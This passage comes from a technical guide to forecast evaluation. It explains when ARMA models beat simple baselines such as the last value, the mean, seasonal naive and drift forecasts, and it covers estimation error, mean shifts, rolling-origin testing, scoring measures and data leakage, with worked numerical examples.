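At φ = 1 the true model has no advantage over the last value, so estimating its parameters can only increase its expected error. Ing, Sin and Yu (2009) prove in *Prediction Errors in Nonstationary Autoregressions of Infinite Order* that, in a model without a constant, estimating φ adds 2σ²/T to the mean squared forecast error for a random walk and σ²/T for a stationary series. More flexible models have the same difficulty. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) fitted three machine-learning models to the differences of one simulated random walk. The last value had an RMSE of 0.96, the neural network 0.98, the support vector machine 1.00 and the random forest 1.01.

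### When a simpler, wrong model forecasts better

The same trade-off determines whether including a moving-average term improves the forecast. If the true model is an ARMA(1,1) with φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, the best AR(1) forecast, which ignores θ, has an MSE only 1.6% above that of the true model. Estimating θ raises the MSE by about 1/T, which is 2% with 50 observations and 1% with 100. The AR(1) should therefore forecast better in the smaller sample and the ARMA(1,1) in the larger one, with equal accuracy at about 63 observations. In the previous section's example, with φ = 0.9 and θ = −0.5, leaving out θ raises the MSE by 11.4%, so estimating it should improve the forecast in much smaller samples.

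Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, mapped this trade-off for φ and θ between −1 and 1. They simulated ARMA(1,1) series of 50 and 100 observations, with 1,000 replications. They fitted an AR(1), an MA(1) and an ARMA(1,1) to each series and compared the mean squared errors (MSE) of their forecasts for the next observation. The AR(1) had the lowest MSE over a sizeable region where θ was not zero and the ARMA(1,1) was the true model. The region shrank as the sample grew.

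In theory, the AR(1) loses no accuracy along two lines on this map: θ = 0, where it is the true model, and θ = −φ, where the two parts of the ARMA(1,1) cancel and the series is white noise. Every pair of coefficients on the second line describes the same series, so they can't be told apart however much data there is. Close to that line, the data contain very little information about φ and θ separately, and the estimates are erratic.

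The map's borders are ragged because the models near them forecast almost equally well, and 1,000 replications are too few to rank them reliably. The map also depends on R's estimation routines, which Costantini and Kunst chose because forecasters commonly use them. The MA(1) had no comparable region of its own, and Costantini and Kunst attribute its poor forecasts to the fitting algorithm. An analyst cannot look up the best model on the map because its axes show the true φ and θ, which are unknown in practice.

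### The cost of searching for a model

Analysts usually choose p and q from the data as well. Trying every value from 0 to 5 for each means comparing 36 models. Analysts often choose among them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures the fit to the training data and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. For deciding whether to add one parameter, the AIC is equivalent in large samples to a test at a significance level of almost 16%, as Costantini and Kunst note. It therefore keeps an unneeded term about one time in six, and in small samples it favours models that are too large even more strongly. If an analyst checked five unneeded terms this way and the results were independent, at least one would be kept more than half the time.

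The unneeded terms that the search keeps also add more forecast error than a typical unneeded term would. An unneeded coefficient has a true value of zero, and the AIC keeps it only if its estimate is at least 1.41 standard errors from zero. If the estimates are normally distributed, the average squared distance from zero is 3.6 squared standard errors for those it keeps, compared with 1 for all such estimates. Each unneeded term kept therefore adds about 3.6σ²/T to the expected squared forecast error, several times the amount given by the k/T rule.

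A model with few terms may forecast best even when more terms would bring it closer to the truth. An ARMA(1,1) with θ = −0.5 is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many lags, whose coefficients halve at each step. Each added lag divides the remaining approximation error by about four but adds another σ²/T of estimation error. Ing and colleagues show that in such cases the best number of lags grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, which here means roughly one more lag each time the sample quadruples.

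The choice between estimating φ and fixing it at one raises a similar problem. Diebold and Kilian recommend first testing whether φ equals one. In their simulations, forecasts that followed the test's result beat forecasts that always used differences in almost every case. Hansen warns against such tests because one-step forecasts based on them do badly when φ is moderately far from one and the test often fails to detect this. These findings are compatible, since Diebold and Kilian also found that always estimating φ was better than testing first for quarterly series of 80 to 200 observations with φ = 0.9. Hansen instead proposes averaging the forecast that estimates φ and the forecast that fixes it at one, with weights taken from the data. This average had a lower expected error than always estimating φ.

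### A shift in the mean

More training data reduce the forecast error that comes from estimating the parameters, but the model can still forecast badly if the series changes. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry developed much of the theory of forecasting after such changes, and identified shifts in the mean as especially damaging.

An AR(1) series with φ = 0.5 and a shock variance of one has variance V = 1.33. Suppose a model has exactly the right parameters, and then the whole series jumps up by 3 and stays there. The first forecast across the jump misses by an extra 3 whichever method produced it. From the next period on, the last value is at the new level and its MSE is back at 1.33. The model still uses the old mean, and each forecast is halfway between that mean and the last value. Its forecasts are therefore too low by (1 − φ)·3 = 1.5 on average, and its MSE is 1 + 1.5²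 = 3.25. Forecasting with the old mean alone is too low by the full 3 on average and has an MSE of 1.33 + 3² = 10.33.

Before the jump, the model's RMSE was 13.4% below that of the last value. Afterwards it is 56% above that of the last value, and nothing in the model corrects the error. At longer horizons the model's forecasts are even closer to the old mean, so four steps ahead its MSE is 9.24, compared with 2.50 for the last value.

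A much smaller jump would reverse the ranking. If the mean moves by δ, the model's MSE rises by (1 − φ)²δ². The model's one-step advantage over the last value is (1 − φ)²V, so the increase cancels it when δ² = V, whatever φ is. A model that isn't refitted therefore loses to the last value once the mean moves by more than one standard deviation of the series.

This kind of loss can easily exceed the loss from estimating a few unneeded parameters. In the simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, irrelevant variables harmed forecasts little compared with a break that affected the series through relevant variables, and a loose selection rule that kept more variables did better.

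### What the remedies cost

Each remedy loses some accuracy in quiet times. The table continues the example with a jump of 3. The figures are one-step MSEs, and those after the jump apply once 20 new observations have come in.

| Forecast | No jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the old parameters | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Last value | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| AR(1) refitted to 100 observations | 1.02 | 1.42 |
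| AR(1) fitted to the latest 20 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| AR(1) for the changes | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Old model plus its last error | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Old model plus the average of its last 4 errors | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Refitting to all the data adds little error if nothing has changed. After the jump, the sample contains 80 old observations and 20 new ones, so the fitted mean has moved only a fifth of the way to the new level. Most of the improvement comes from the change in φ. A series with two levels looks more persistent than it is, so the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.76, which keeps the forecast closer to the last value. (The 1.42 leaves out sampling error.) *(When) Do Long Autoregressions Account for Changes in Parameters?* (Demetrescu and Hassler, 2013) proves a stronger result for autoregressions whose number of lags grows with the sample: if the analyst ignores a break in the mean, the estimated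 coefficients add up to one in the limit, and the forecasts adapt to the new level.

In *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008) study updating, differencing and intercept correction in economic models that pull several series towards a long-run relation. They find that refitting after a shift in that relation can remove the pull.

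A short window does best in the table because all 20 of its observations come from after the jump. By Magnus and Pesaran's figures, the MSE with only ten such observations would be about 1.33, the same as for the last value. If the window also included observations from before the jump, its fitted mean would fall between the two levels. If no jump occurs, the short window raises the MSE by 13%, while the full sample raises it by 2%.

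Differencing removes the old mean from the forecast. The last value is the simplest forecast of this kind, and an AR(1) for the changes is slightly better here because a partial fall tends to follow a rise. Neither makes full use of the series' tendency to return to its mean, so both are less accurate than the true model as long as the mean doesn't change.

Intercept correction keeps the old model and adds its recent error to the next forecast. If the forecasts have been 1.5 too low, the correction raises them by 1.5. But the last error also contains the last shock, which does not affect later errors, so the MSE doubles from 1 to 2. Averaging m errors reduces it to 1 + 1/m, if they all come after the jump. Matching the last-value forecast takes three errors when φ = 0.5 and 19 when φ = 0.9, and the mean may move again before 19 have accumulated.

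## Which simple forecast should the model have to beat?

The baseline should be the forecast that a competent person would use for the series if nobody had built the model. A weaker baseline makes the model look better than it is. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends comparing a new method with reasonable alternatives, and describes an unfair comparison in which two researchers fitted their own model to 28 observations and the competing model to only two. Unsuitable baselines are usually harder to spot. The last value is hard to beat for a share price but easy to beat for hourly solar power, because output at dawn is a poor guide to output at noon.

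### The last value or the mean

For a series with no trend or seasonal pattern, the last value is the better baseline if the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon exceeds 0.5, and the training mean is better otherwise. The forecasting software that Gogas presented in October 2026 uses only the training rows to select the stronger of these two baselines, then compares every model with it.

An analyst can apply a version of this rule by hand. For one-step forecasts, the analyst compares the mean squared change from one value to the next with the mean squared distance from the training mean, using only the training set. In the series 10, 13, 12, 16, 14, the squared changes are 9, 1, 16 and 4, which average 7.5. The squared distances from the mean of 13 average 4, so the mean is the baseline to beat, although five values are too few for a reliable choice. For forecasts h steps ahead, the analyst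 uses changes over h steps, and the baseline may differ between horizons.

Choosing the baseline using only the training rows keeps the comparison fair. Picking the one that did better on the test set would use information the model doesn't have, while picking the worse one would make the model look too good.

In Gogas's simulated unemployment data, the rule selected the random walk, which beat the machine-learning model. The training mean would have been much easier to beat, since the model's RMSE was at least 64% below that of any constant forecast.

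### Seasonal series

Both of these baselines can forecast poorly when a series has a regular cycle. The usual baseline is then the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For monthly data with a yearly pattern, the forecast for next July is last July's value.

Suppose that a smooth yearly wave accounts for 80% of the variance V of a monthly series and independent noise for the other 20%. The seasonal naive forecast predicts the wave exactly, so its error contains only last year's noise and this year's, and its MSE is 0.4V. The last value has an MSE of 0.61V one month ahead. Six months ahead, when it predicts summer from winter, its MSE is 3.6V, much worse than the training mean's MSE of V.

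Even the seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat on this series. Forecasting July with the average of the last ten Julys removes most of the noise that comes from relying on a single past value. Its MSE is 0.22V, and its RMSE is 26% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. A model that beat the seasonal naive forecast by 20% would still be less accurate than these monthly averages. If the seasonal pattern changes from year to year, the advantage of the long average shrinks and may disappear.

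*IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters on 187 forecasting tasks from nine sources, mostly industrial sensors and electricity data. For the industrial sources, it used a seasonal period only if a physical or calendar cycle applied to the whole task, fit within the history available to the model, and showed up in the autocorrelations or the spectrum. Where it set no such period, its seasonal naive forecast repeats the last value.

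Each forecast's score is its scaled absolute error, with the seasonal naive forecast set to 1.000. The last value scored 1.217 across all nine sources. The two forecasts were identical on five of them, so the whole difference came from the four with a cycle. On those, the last value scored 2.05 for household and business electricity use, 1.74 for solar power, and 1.28 each for a microgrid and a set of transformers. The geometric mean of these four scores is about 1.56, so the overall figure understates the gap where a cycle exists.

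The choice of simple forecast changes how successful a model appears. On the solar data, TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, scored 0.869, meaning its error was 13% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, which copies the previous cycle. Its error would be 50% lower than that of the last value. A model that scored 1.5 would also beat the last value, with an error 14% lower, even though its error would be 50% higher than that of the seasonal naive forecast.

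### Growing series

A series that grows needs a baseline that grows too, either the linear trend or the drift forecast. Which one is suitable depends on how the series grows.

The linear trend suits a series that varies around a fixed line. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression IV* calls such a series trend-stationary, meaning it is the sum of a deterministic trend and a stationary process. The drift forecast suits a random walk with drift, which moves up by some average amount each period but does not return to a fixed line.

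The cost of choosing wrongly can be calculated. The table gives one-step MSEs after 100 training observations, with a shock variance of one.

| Series | Linear-trend forecast | Drift forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line plus independent noise | 1.04 | 2.02 |
| Random walk with drift | 13.9 | 1.01 |

On a line plus noise, the drift forecast starts from the latest value and carries its noise forward, which roughly doubles the MSE. Using the trend forecast on a random walk increases the error much more. By the end of the sample, a random walk has usually moved some distance from the line through its past, and the trend forecast jumps back to that line, so its RMSE is 3.7 times that of the drift forecast. For one-step forecasts, drift is therefore the safer baseline if the analyst can't tell whether the series is a line plus noise or a random walk.

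Many series fall between these cases, with deviations from the line that last a long time but eventually die out. The drift forecast is then better at short horizons and the line is better at long ones. Similarly, in a series without growth, the last value is better at short horizons and the mean is better at long ones.

A good fit to the training data does not show which simple forecast the model should have to beat. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a straight line fitted to a random walk with no drift has an R² of around 0.44, whatever the length of the sample. On 100 independent values, a fitted line would have an average R² of about 0.01, and more data would bring it closer to zero. More data do not lower the R² for a random walk, because the series wanders further from its starting point as the sample grows,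 and a sloping line captures a good part of that movement. Standard significance tests are also strongly biased towards finding a trend in such a series.

An analyst who believes the trend is real may then subtract the line and fit an ARMA model to the residuals. Nelson and Kang warn that subtracting a line from a random walk creates apparent cycles in the residuals. The ARMA model would fit these cycles, and it could still beat the linear trend by a wide margin on the test set. With 100 training observations from a driftless random walk, repeating the last value gives a one-step RMSE 73% below that of the trend line.

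The drift forecast can also do worse than the last value because its one parameter has to be estimated. For a random walk, adding the estimated drift improves on the last value, at any horizon, only if the true average change exceeds σ/√(T−1), where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. When T is 100, this threshold is about a tenth of σ. In a study that Armstrong cites, Schnaars forecast annual sales of consumer products up to five years ahead for 98 series, and the last value was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods. Even when a series is growing, the last value should stay in the comparison until the drift forecast has beaten it on the training data.

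### Exponential smoothing as a stricter baseline

Even without a trend or a season, the last value copies all the noise in the latest observation. A slightly more elaborate baseline corrects this. It is the ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant, which economists also call the integrated moving-average or IMA(1,1) model:

y(t) = y(t−1) + ε(t) + θ·ε(t−1)

Its forecast is the last value plus θ times the last forecast error. Suppose the forecast for this month was 10, the actual value was 14, and θ is −0.5. The next forecast is 14 − 0.5·4 = 12, because the model treats half of the error as temporary. When θ lies between −1 and 0, this is simple exponential smoothing. The latest value gets a weight of 1 + θ, and each older value gets −θ times the weight of the value after it.

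Varying the single parameter θ thus moves the forecast between the two standard baselines. The forecast is the last value when θ = 0, and it approaches the average of the past data as θ approaches −1 and the weights become nearly equal.

The smoothed forecast is a useful baseline because few series outside financial markets behave like pure random walks. Monthly sales, for example, may shift permanently when a large customer leaves, but also fluctuate temporarily because of holidays or late deliveries. A random walk plus independent noise is an IMA(1,1) with a negative θ. On such a series, the last value has an MSE of (1 + θ²)σ², while the smoothed forecast has an MSE of σ² plus roughly σ²/T for estimating θ. With θ = −0.5 and a long sample, smoothing lowers the RMSE by 10.6%.

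Much of an ARMA model's advantage over the last value may come from smoothing of this kind. For the ARMA(1,1) series with φ = 0.9 and θ = −0.5, the true model has an MSE of 1, compared with 1.368 for the last value and 1.044 for exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.42 on the latest observation. The true model's RMSE is 14.5% below that of the last value but only 2.1% below that of the smoothed forecast. Knowing that the series returns to a fixed mean therefore improves the one-step forecast very little here.

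Comparing the model with an IMA(1,1) tests whether the additional terms improve on one parameter. Since the IMA(1,1) is itself an ARIMA model, this comparison can't show whether modelling is worthwhile at all. The last value should therefore stay as a benchmark alongside exponential smoothing.

### A baseline that suits the total but not its parts

Armstrong suggests that the method already in use is usually a reasonable alternative, but a 2026 study shows that this depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed tested 24 methods and a textbook reference on monthly transaction values at the firm where they work, a marketplace for technical field service. The firm's own method takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

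For the total across all customers, the firm's method came second of 19, and no other method was significantly better. Islam and Mohammed then forecast each of 1,887 customers separately, up to six months ahead. The table shows some of the results as an average scaled RMSE, where lower is better.

| Forecast for individual customers | Rank out of 25 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained model | 3 | 0.831 |
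| Three-month weighted average | 7 | 0.850 |
| Linear trend | 19 | 0.908 |
| Same month last year with momentum (in use) | 23 | 1.090 |
| Same month last year | 24 | 1.100 |

TimesFM 2.5's score was 24% lower than that of the method in use, but only 2% lower than that of the three-month weighted average, a close relative of exponential smoothing. A reader who saw only the 24% figure would conclude that the firm needed a large pretrained model, when the weighted average would have provided nearly all of the improvement.

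This is because customers' individual ups and downs largely cancel in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal series. In a typical month, total spending moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32% of its own. A seasonal forecast for one customer repeats that customer's spending from the same month last year, which is mostly noise.

Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on public sales data from Walmart, with a baseline of the same type and six other simple methods. The baseline ranked first for total sales but last for individual products in individual stores, where all six alternatives were significantly better. On Australian tourism data, whose individual series are smoother, it again ranked first for the total and last for individual series, but only one of the six alternatives was significantly better. An analyst should therefore choose a baseline that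 suits the series the model will forecast, even if another baseline has worked well for years on the total.

### Monthly averages of daily data

It is easy to pick the wrong last value when the data are averages. Statistical agencies and central banks often publish exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices as monthly averages of daily figures. If the daily series is a random walk, the best forecast for June's average is the value on 31 May, because that is the expected value for every day in June. May's average, the obvious no-change forecast, is centred on the middle of the month, so it is about two weeks out of date by 31 May.

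Averaging also makes an unpredictable series look predictable. If the rate rises sharply on 20 May, the rise affects only the last third of May's average but all of June's, so the average rises in both months. *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) is the classic source for this effect. For averages over m days, the correlation between successive changes in the average is (m² − 1)/(2(2m² + 1)). With 21 trading days in a month this is 0.249, and it approaches 0.25 as m increases.

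An ARMA model fitted to the monthly changes will capture this correlation. The averages follow an IMA(1,1) with θ of about 0.27, so the best forecast from monthly averages is the last average plus roughly a quarter of the last forecast error. The next table compares three forecasts of next month's average, with MSEs in units of the daily shock variance.

| Forecast of next month's average | MSE |
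|---|---|
| This month's average | 14.0 |
| Best ARMA forecast from monthly averages | 13.1 |
| Final daily value of this month | 7.5 |

The model's RMSE is 3.4% lower than that of a forecast that repeats this month's average, even though the daily series is unpredictable. But it is 32% higher than that of a forecast that uses the month's final daily value, which requires no modelling. If the daily figures are unavailable, comparing the model with an IMA(1,1) with θ fixed at 0.27 at least removes the advantage that averaging creates.

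*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper by Martin McCarthy and Stephen Snudden, uses data from many countries to compare two simple forecasts of the monthly average exchange rate: last month's month-end value and last month's average. For nominal rates between two currencies, the month-end value had a median RMSE 24% lower one month ahead, close to the 27% in the paper's simulated random walk. The gap was 7% at three months, and there was none at twelve.

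Changing the baseline reversed the paper's conclusion about these rates. Models that used daily or month-end data significantly beat last month's average in 74 to 80% of countries, but the same forecasts significantly beat the month-end value in only 3 or 4%. Models that used only monthly averages rarely beat either baseline, which suggests that a theoretical gain of 3.4% is too small to outweigh estimation error or to be detected by a test. The larger but misleading gain over last month's average came from using the latest daily value in the model but not in the baseline.

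Forecasts of direction have the same problem. In a chapter of *Essays in Empirical Macroeconomics and Finance* written with Snudden, McCarthy (2023) simulated daily random walks and used the month-end value to predict whether the next monthly average would be above or below the last one. The prediction was right 74% of the time. The chapter also proves that if the change is measured from the month-end value instead, no forecast has an expected success rate above 50%.

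This mistake is common in published research. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* surveys 19 studies of average effective exchange rates, which measure a currency against those of a country's trading partners, and 18 of average rates between two currencies. Every comparison with a no-change forecast used the previous period's average. Snudden (2021), in *Predictability of Aggregated Time Series*, extends the argument to other aggregated economic series and advises fitting models to end-of-period observations even if the target is an average.

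A model can still beat the stricter baseline, the month-end value. For inflation-adjusted effective exchange rates, models that used daily or month-end data beat it significantly in 41 to 56% of countries. These rates behave less like random walks, and the month-end value had a median RMSE only 3% below that of last month's average.

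## How is the out-of-sample comparison carried out?

The model and the simple forecasts must predict the same dates from the same information, and the analyst must make every choice before looking at those dates. In a 2000 review of such tests, Tashman noted that researchers had paid attention to their choice of series and error measures but had not formally analysed how they ran the tests. This made their studies hard to replicate and compare.

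### The procedure

1. Split the series by date. Duke University's forecasting notes recommend holding back at least 20% of the data if there are plenty, and perhaps half of a very long series. The steps below use the earlier split of 100 months, with months 81 to 100 as the test set.
2. Choose the order of the model and the baselines on the training set alone. The analyst can use the AIC, or run a small version of the whole procedure inside the training set, for example by fitting candidates to months 1 to 60 and comparing them on months 61 to 80.
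3. Fix the horizon. A shop that orders stock three months ahead needs a test of three-month forecasts, even if the model does better at one month.
4. Forecast from successive origins. Every method first forecasts from month 80. The origin then moves to month 81, whose actual value is now available, and every method forecasts again. With an expanding window, the training data grow by one month each time. With a rolling window, the oldest month drops out, so the model always uses the latest 80.
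5. Score all the methods on the same dates. If the ARMA fit fails at one origin, the analyst drops that date for every method or uses a substitute forecast chosen in advance.
6. Report the RMSE separately for each horizon.

At each new origin, the analyst can refit the model or keep the old coefficients and only add the new observation. Hewamalage and colleagues describe refitting as the usual practice for ARIMA models and recommend an expanding window for short series. A rolling window is more useful when the mean may have shifted.

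Longer horizons leave fewer forecasts to score. If the test months are 81 to 100, there are 20 one-month forecasts but only nine twelve-month forecasts, for months 92 to 100. If each RMSE is computed from all the forecasts at its horizon, the two may differ because the later months were unusually calm or turbulent. Scoring both horizons on months 92 to 100 removes this source of difference.

The R function tsCV, described in R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation*, applies any forecasting method from successive origins and returns the errors. The training window expands unless the user sets a fixed length. *Measures of forecast accuracy*, a worked example with annual data on anchovy, uses tsCV on an ARIMA(0,1,1). With an expanding window, the RMSE was 0.226 one year ahead and 0.381 four years ahead, so a single figure for all horizons would have hidden a large difference. A ten-year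 rolling window gave almost the same one-year RMSE, 0.229.

The anchovy example also compares the model with the drift forecast, but only on the last two years, 1988 and 1989. The model's RMSE was 0.320, 37% lower than the drift forecast's 0.510. This is a large reduction, but it is based on two forecasts made from one origin.

### A worked example with six test values

Suppose the training data have a mean of 10 and end at 12, and an AR(1) fitted to them has φ = 0.6. A straight line fitted to the same data gives 10.8 for the first test period and rises by 0.1 per period. The analyst keeps all coefficients fixed and makes one-step forecasts, so each AR(1) forecast is 10 + 0.6·(previous value − 10).

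| Period | Actual | AR(1) | Last value | Training mean | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.20 | 12.0 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 10.60 | 11.0 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 10.24 | 10.4 | 10 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 10.90 | 11.5 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 9.76 | 9.6 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 9.94 | 9.9 | 10 | 11.3 |
| RMSE | | 0.828 | 1.086 | 0.839 | 0.888 |

The ARMA model's errors are −0.2, −0.2, 1.26, −1.3, 0.14 and 0.86. Their squares add up to 4.117, which gives an MSE of 0.686 and an RMSE of 0.828. The RMSE is 24% lower than the last value's, 7% lower than the straight line's and 1% lower than the training mean's.

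If the true φ were 0.6, we would expect a different ranking. The last value should forecast better than the mean, because the autocorrelation exceeds 0.5, and the true model's RMSE should be 11% below that of the last value and 20% below that of the mean. Six forecasts are far too few to show whether the model's lead over either baseline is more than luck, and a single period can change the result. Without period 4, when the series fell from 11.5 to 9.6, the model's lead over the mean would be 23% instead of 1%.

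### Forecasting the whole test set from one origin

A common mistake is to fit the model once and forecast the entire test set from the end of the training data. The forecasts of a stationary ARMA model return to the mean, so for most of a long test set they are almost the same as the training mean they are being compared with. In an AR(1) model with φ = 0.9, less than a tenth of the last value's deviation from the mean remains in the forecast after 22 steps.

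The next table shows the effect for a test set of 100 periods. It gives the expected RMSE in standard deviations of the series, assuming that the forecaster knows the true AR(1), with φ = 0.9.

| Forecast | All from one origin | Origin moved every period |
|---|---|---|
| True AR(1) | 0.978 | 0.436 |
| Last value | 1.349 | 0.447 |
| Mean | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When forecasts are made from one origin, the model's RMSE is only 2% below that of the mean and 27% below that of the last value. For one-step forecasts, its RMSE is less than half that of the mean, and 2.5% below that of the last value when both are updated every period. Both comparisons are fair, but the first column measures accuracy up to 100 periods ahead and the second measures accuracy for the next period.

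Comparing a model from one column with a baseline from the other is never fair. An analyst might call the model's forecasting function once, then create the last-value forecast by shifting the actual series down one row. The baseline then uses each new observation, while the model uses none of them. The true model's RMSE is 0.978 and the baseline's is 0.447, so the model's error looks more than twice as large, even though the model would be more accurate if both used the same observations. Updating the model but not the last value gives the model an unfair lead of 68%.

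In Hewamalage and colleagues' example of a monthly seasonal series, the last-value forecast had an RMSE of 31.23 when they updated it and 37.10 when they left it at the final training value. An exponential smoothing model had an RMSE of 29.93, which is 4% or 19% lower, depending on whether the last-value forecast was updated.

Even if every method forecasts from the same origin, the result depends heavily on that origin. In the six-value example, forecasting all six values from the last training value, 12, gives the model an RMSE of 0.617. This is lower than the 0.828 it had with updating, even though it used less information. The last-value forecast stays at 12 and has an RMSE of 1.603, so the model's RMSE is 62% lower. If the training set had ended one period later, at 11.0, the last-value forecast would have had an RMSE of 0.874 on the remaining five periods, and the model's would have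 been only 23% lower.

Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that an outlier or a level shift can also make a poor model beat a more suitable one by luck when the test uses a single origin. A single origin provides only one forecast at each horizon, so the analyst has to average over horizons to get an RMSE. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that this combines very different forecasts. The latest values may dominate a one-step forecast but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where the trend and seasonal pattern matter most.

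Plots can make these mistakes harder to notice. An updated last-value forecast looks excellent on a graph because it is the actual series moved one period to the right. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the forecast error is the vertical gap. A last-value forecast from one origin is a flat line, so it looks like a failure even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. On a simulated random walk, Hewamalage and colleagues found that this flat line had an RMSE of 3.04 over 60 periods, compared with 6.44 for a fitted ARIMA model and 35.22 for a neural network whose forecasts looked more realistic.

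### Scores that contain a baseline

Several common scores combine the model's error and a baseline's error in one number. They use different baselines, and only some compare squared errors, so the same forecasts can get very different scores. The last column gives the AR(1)'s scores in the six-value example.

| Score | Definition | Baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative RMSE | RMSE / RMSE of baseline | Any, on the test set | 0.763 (last value), 0.988 (mean) |
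| Theil's U2 | Relative RMSE after dividing each error by the previous actual value | Last value, on the test set | 0.788 |
| Skill score | 1 − MSE / MSE of baseline | Any, on the test set | 0.419 (last value), 0.024 (mean) |
| Out-of-sample R² | 1 − MSE / MSE of training mean | Training mean, on the test set | 0.024 |
| MASE | Mean absolute error / mean absolute one-step change in the training data | Last value, on the training set | Depends on the training data |

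The skill score is one minus the square of the relative RMSE. A 24% cut in RMSE therefore gives a skill score of 0.42. For small improvements, the skill score is about twice the percentage cut in RMSE.

The usual R² function in statistical software compares the model with the mean of the test values. A forecaster could not have known that mean, which is 10.53 in the example. Predicting it every period would have given an RMSE of 0.647, so the model's R² is −0.64. Against the training mean of 10, which the forecaster did know, the model's R² is 0.024. Neither version compares the model with the last value, so a model can have a high R² and still forecast worse than the last value, as in Gogas's unemployment data.

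Two statistics are called Theil's U. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil’s Inequality Coefficients* explains that only the second, U2, equals 1 when the forecast is as accurate as the last value. The first, U1, always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't compare the forecast with a simple one. It divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean square of the actual values and that of the forecasts, so forecasts that are too large can score better.

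The Economics Network demonstrates this with a series that alternates between −1 and 1. The first forecast is zero in all but the final period and has an MSE of 0.98. The second is always three times the actual value and has an MSE of 4. U1 is 0.96 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so it wrongly ranks the second as better. U2 is 0.50 for the first and 1.00 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

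*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, as a score that works for series on different scales, including those with zeros or negative values, where percentage errors can be infinite or misleading. MASE can also score a single forecast, because its denominator comes from the training data.

That denominator makes the MASE easy to misread as a comparison with the last value on the test set. In the six-value example, the model's mean absolute error is 0.66 and the last value's is 0.97. If the training series had moved by 0.8 per period on average, the model's MASE would be 0.83 and the last value's would be 1.21, because the series moved more in the test period. The misreading gets worse at longer horizons. On a random walk, errors twelve steps ahead are about √12 ≈ 3.5 times as large as one-step errors, so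 the last value itself has a MASE of about 3.5. A model with a MASE of 2.5 at that horizon would be considerably more accurate than the last value, even though its score is above 1.

Whatever the score, the analyst should average the model's errors and the baseline's errors separately before dividing one by the other. Hyndman and Koehler warn that the ratio of two individual errors has an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the baseline's error can be almost zero. In the example, the model's mean absolute error is 0.66, which is 6% lower than the training mean's 0.70. Dividing the individual absolute errors first gives ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.84, 3.25, 1.4 and 1.075, whose average of 1.21 wrongly suggests that the model is 21% worse.

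### How the test data leak into the forecasts

A comparison overstates a method's accuracy if its forecasts use information that was not available at the forecast origin. This is called data leakage.

It is a mistake to present a model's fit to old data as a record of its forecasts, because the model's coefficients are estimated from the whole training set, including later values. Software usually reports one-step fitted values for the training period, and on a graph they look like forecasts. The course slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* point out that the simple methods have the same problem, since the fitted value of the mean method is the average of all the data. In the anchovy example, an automatically chosen model had an RMSE of 0.177 on the training years and 0.370 on the two test years.

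Leakage can also occur before any model is fitted, when the analyst smooths or rescales the whole series and then splits it. A centred five-month average for December includes values from the following January and February. Hewamalage and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated random walk, where no method can truly beat the last value. They separated the series into fast and slow components, forecast each one, and added the forecasts. They made 20-step forecasts from 50 origins.

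| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Last value | 3.46 |
| Components computed once from the whole series | 3.12 |
| Components recomputed at each origin | 5.65 |

The method appears to be 10% better than the last value with leakage, but is 63% worse without it. The slow components caused the leak, because their value at any date depends partly on later values of the series. An analyst can check a complete forecasting program for leakage by running it on many simulated random walks. If it beats the last value on average, it is using future data.

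A leak can also favour the baseline. If the analyst computes the "training" mean from all the data, the baseline moves towards the test values and becomes unfairly hard to beat. The R² calculation above is the extreme case because its baseline is the test mean, which turns the model's 1% lead into a 28% deficit.

Revised data cause a less visible leak. Statistical agencies often revise figures such as GDP for years after first publishing them, so a test on today's version of the series gives the model numbers that no forecaster had at the time. The remedy is to use the figures available at each forecast origin, for both the model and the baseline, and to decide beforehand whether the first or a later release counts as the actual value.

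Publication delays have a similar effect. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary figures for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five don't get the forecast until the day it predicts.

Duke University's notes warn that an analyst who tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest test error may overfit the test data. Suppose 20 models forecast exactly as well as the baseline, and chance adds an independent error to each one's relative RMSE, with a standard deviation of 3%. On average, the best of them will appear about 5.6% better than the baseline, which is a larger improvement than many correct ARMA models could achieve. The analyst should therefore choose among candidates using only the training set, then use the test set once.

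### Cross-validation when the series is short

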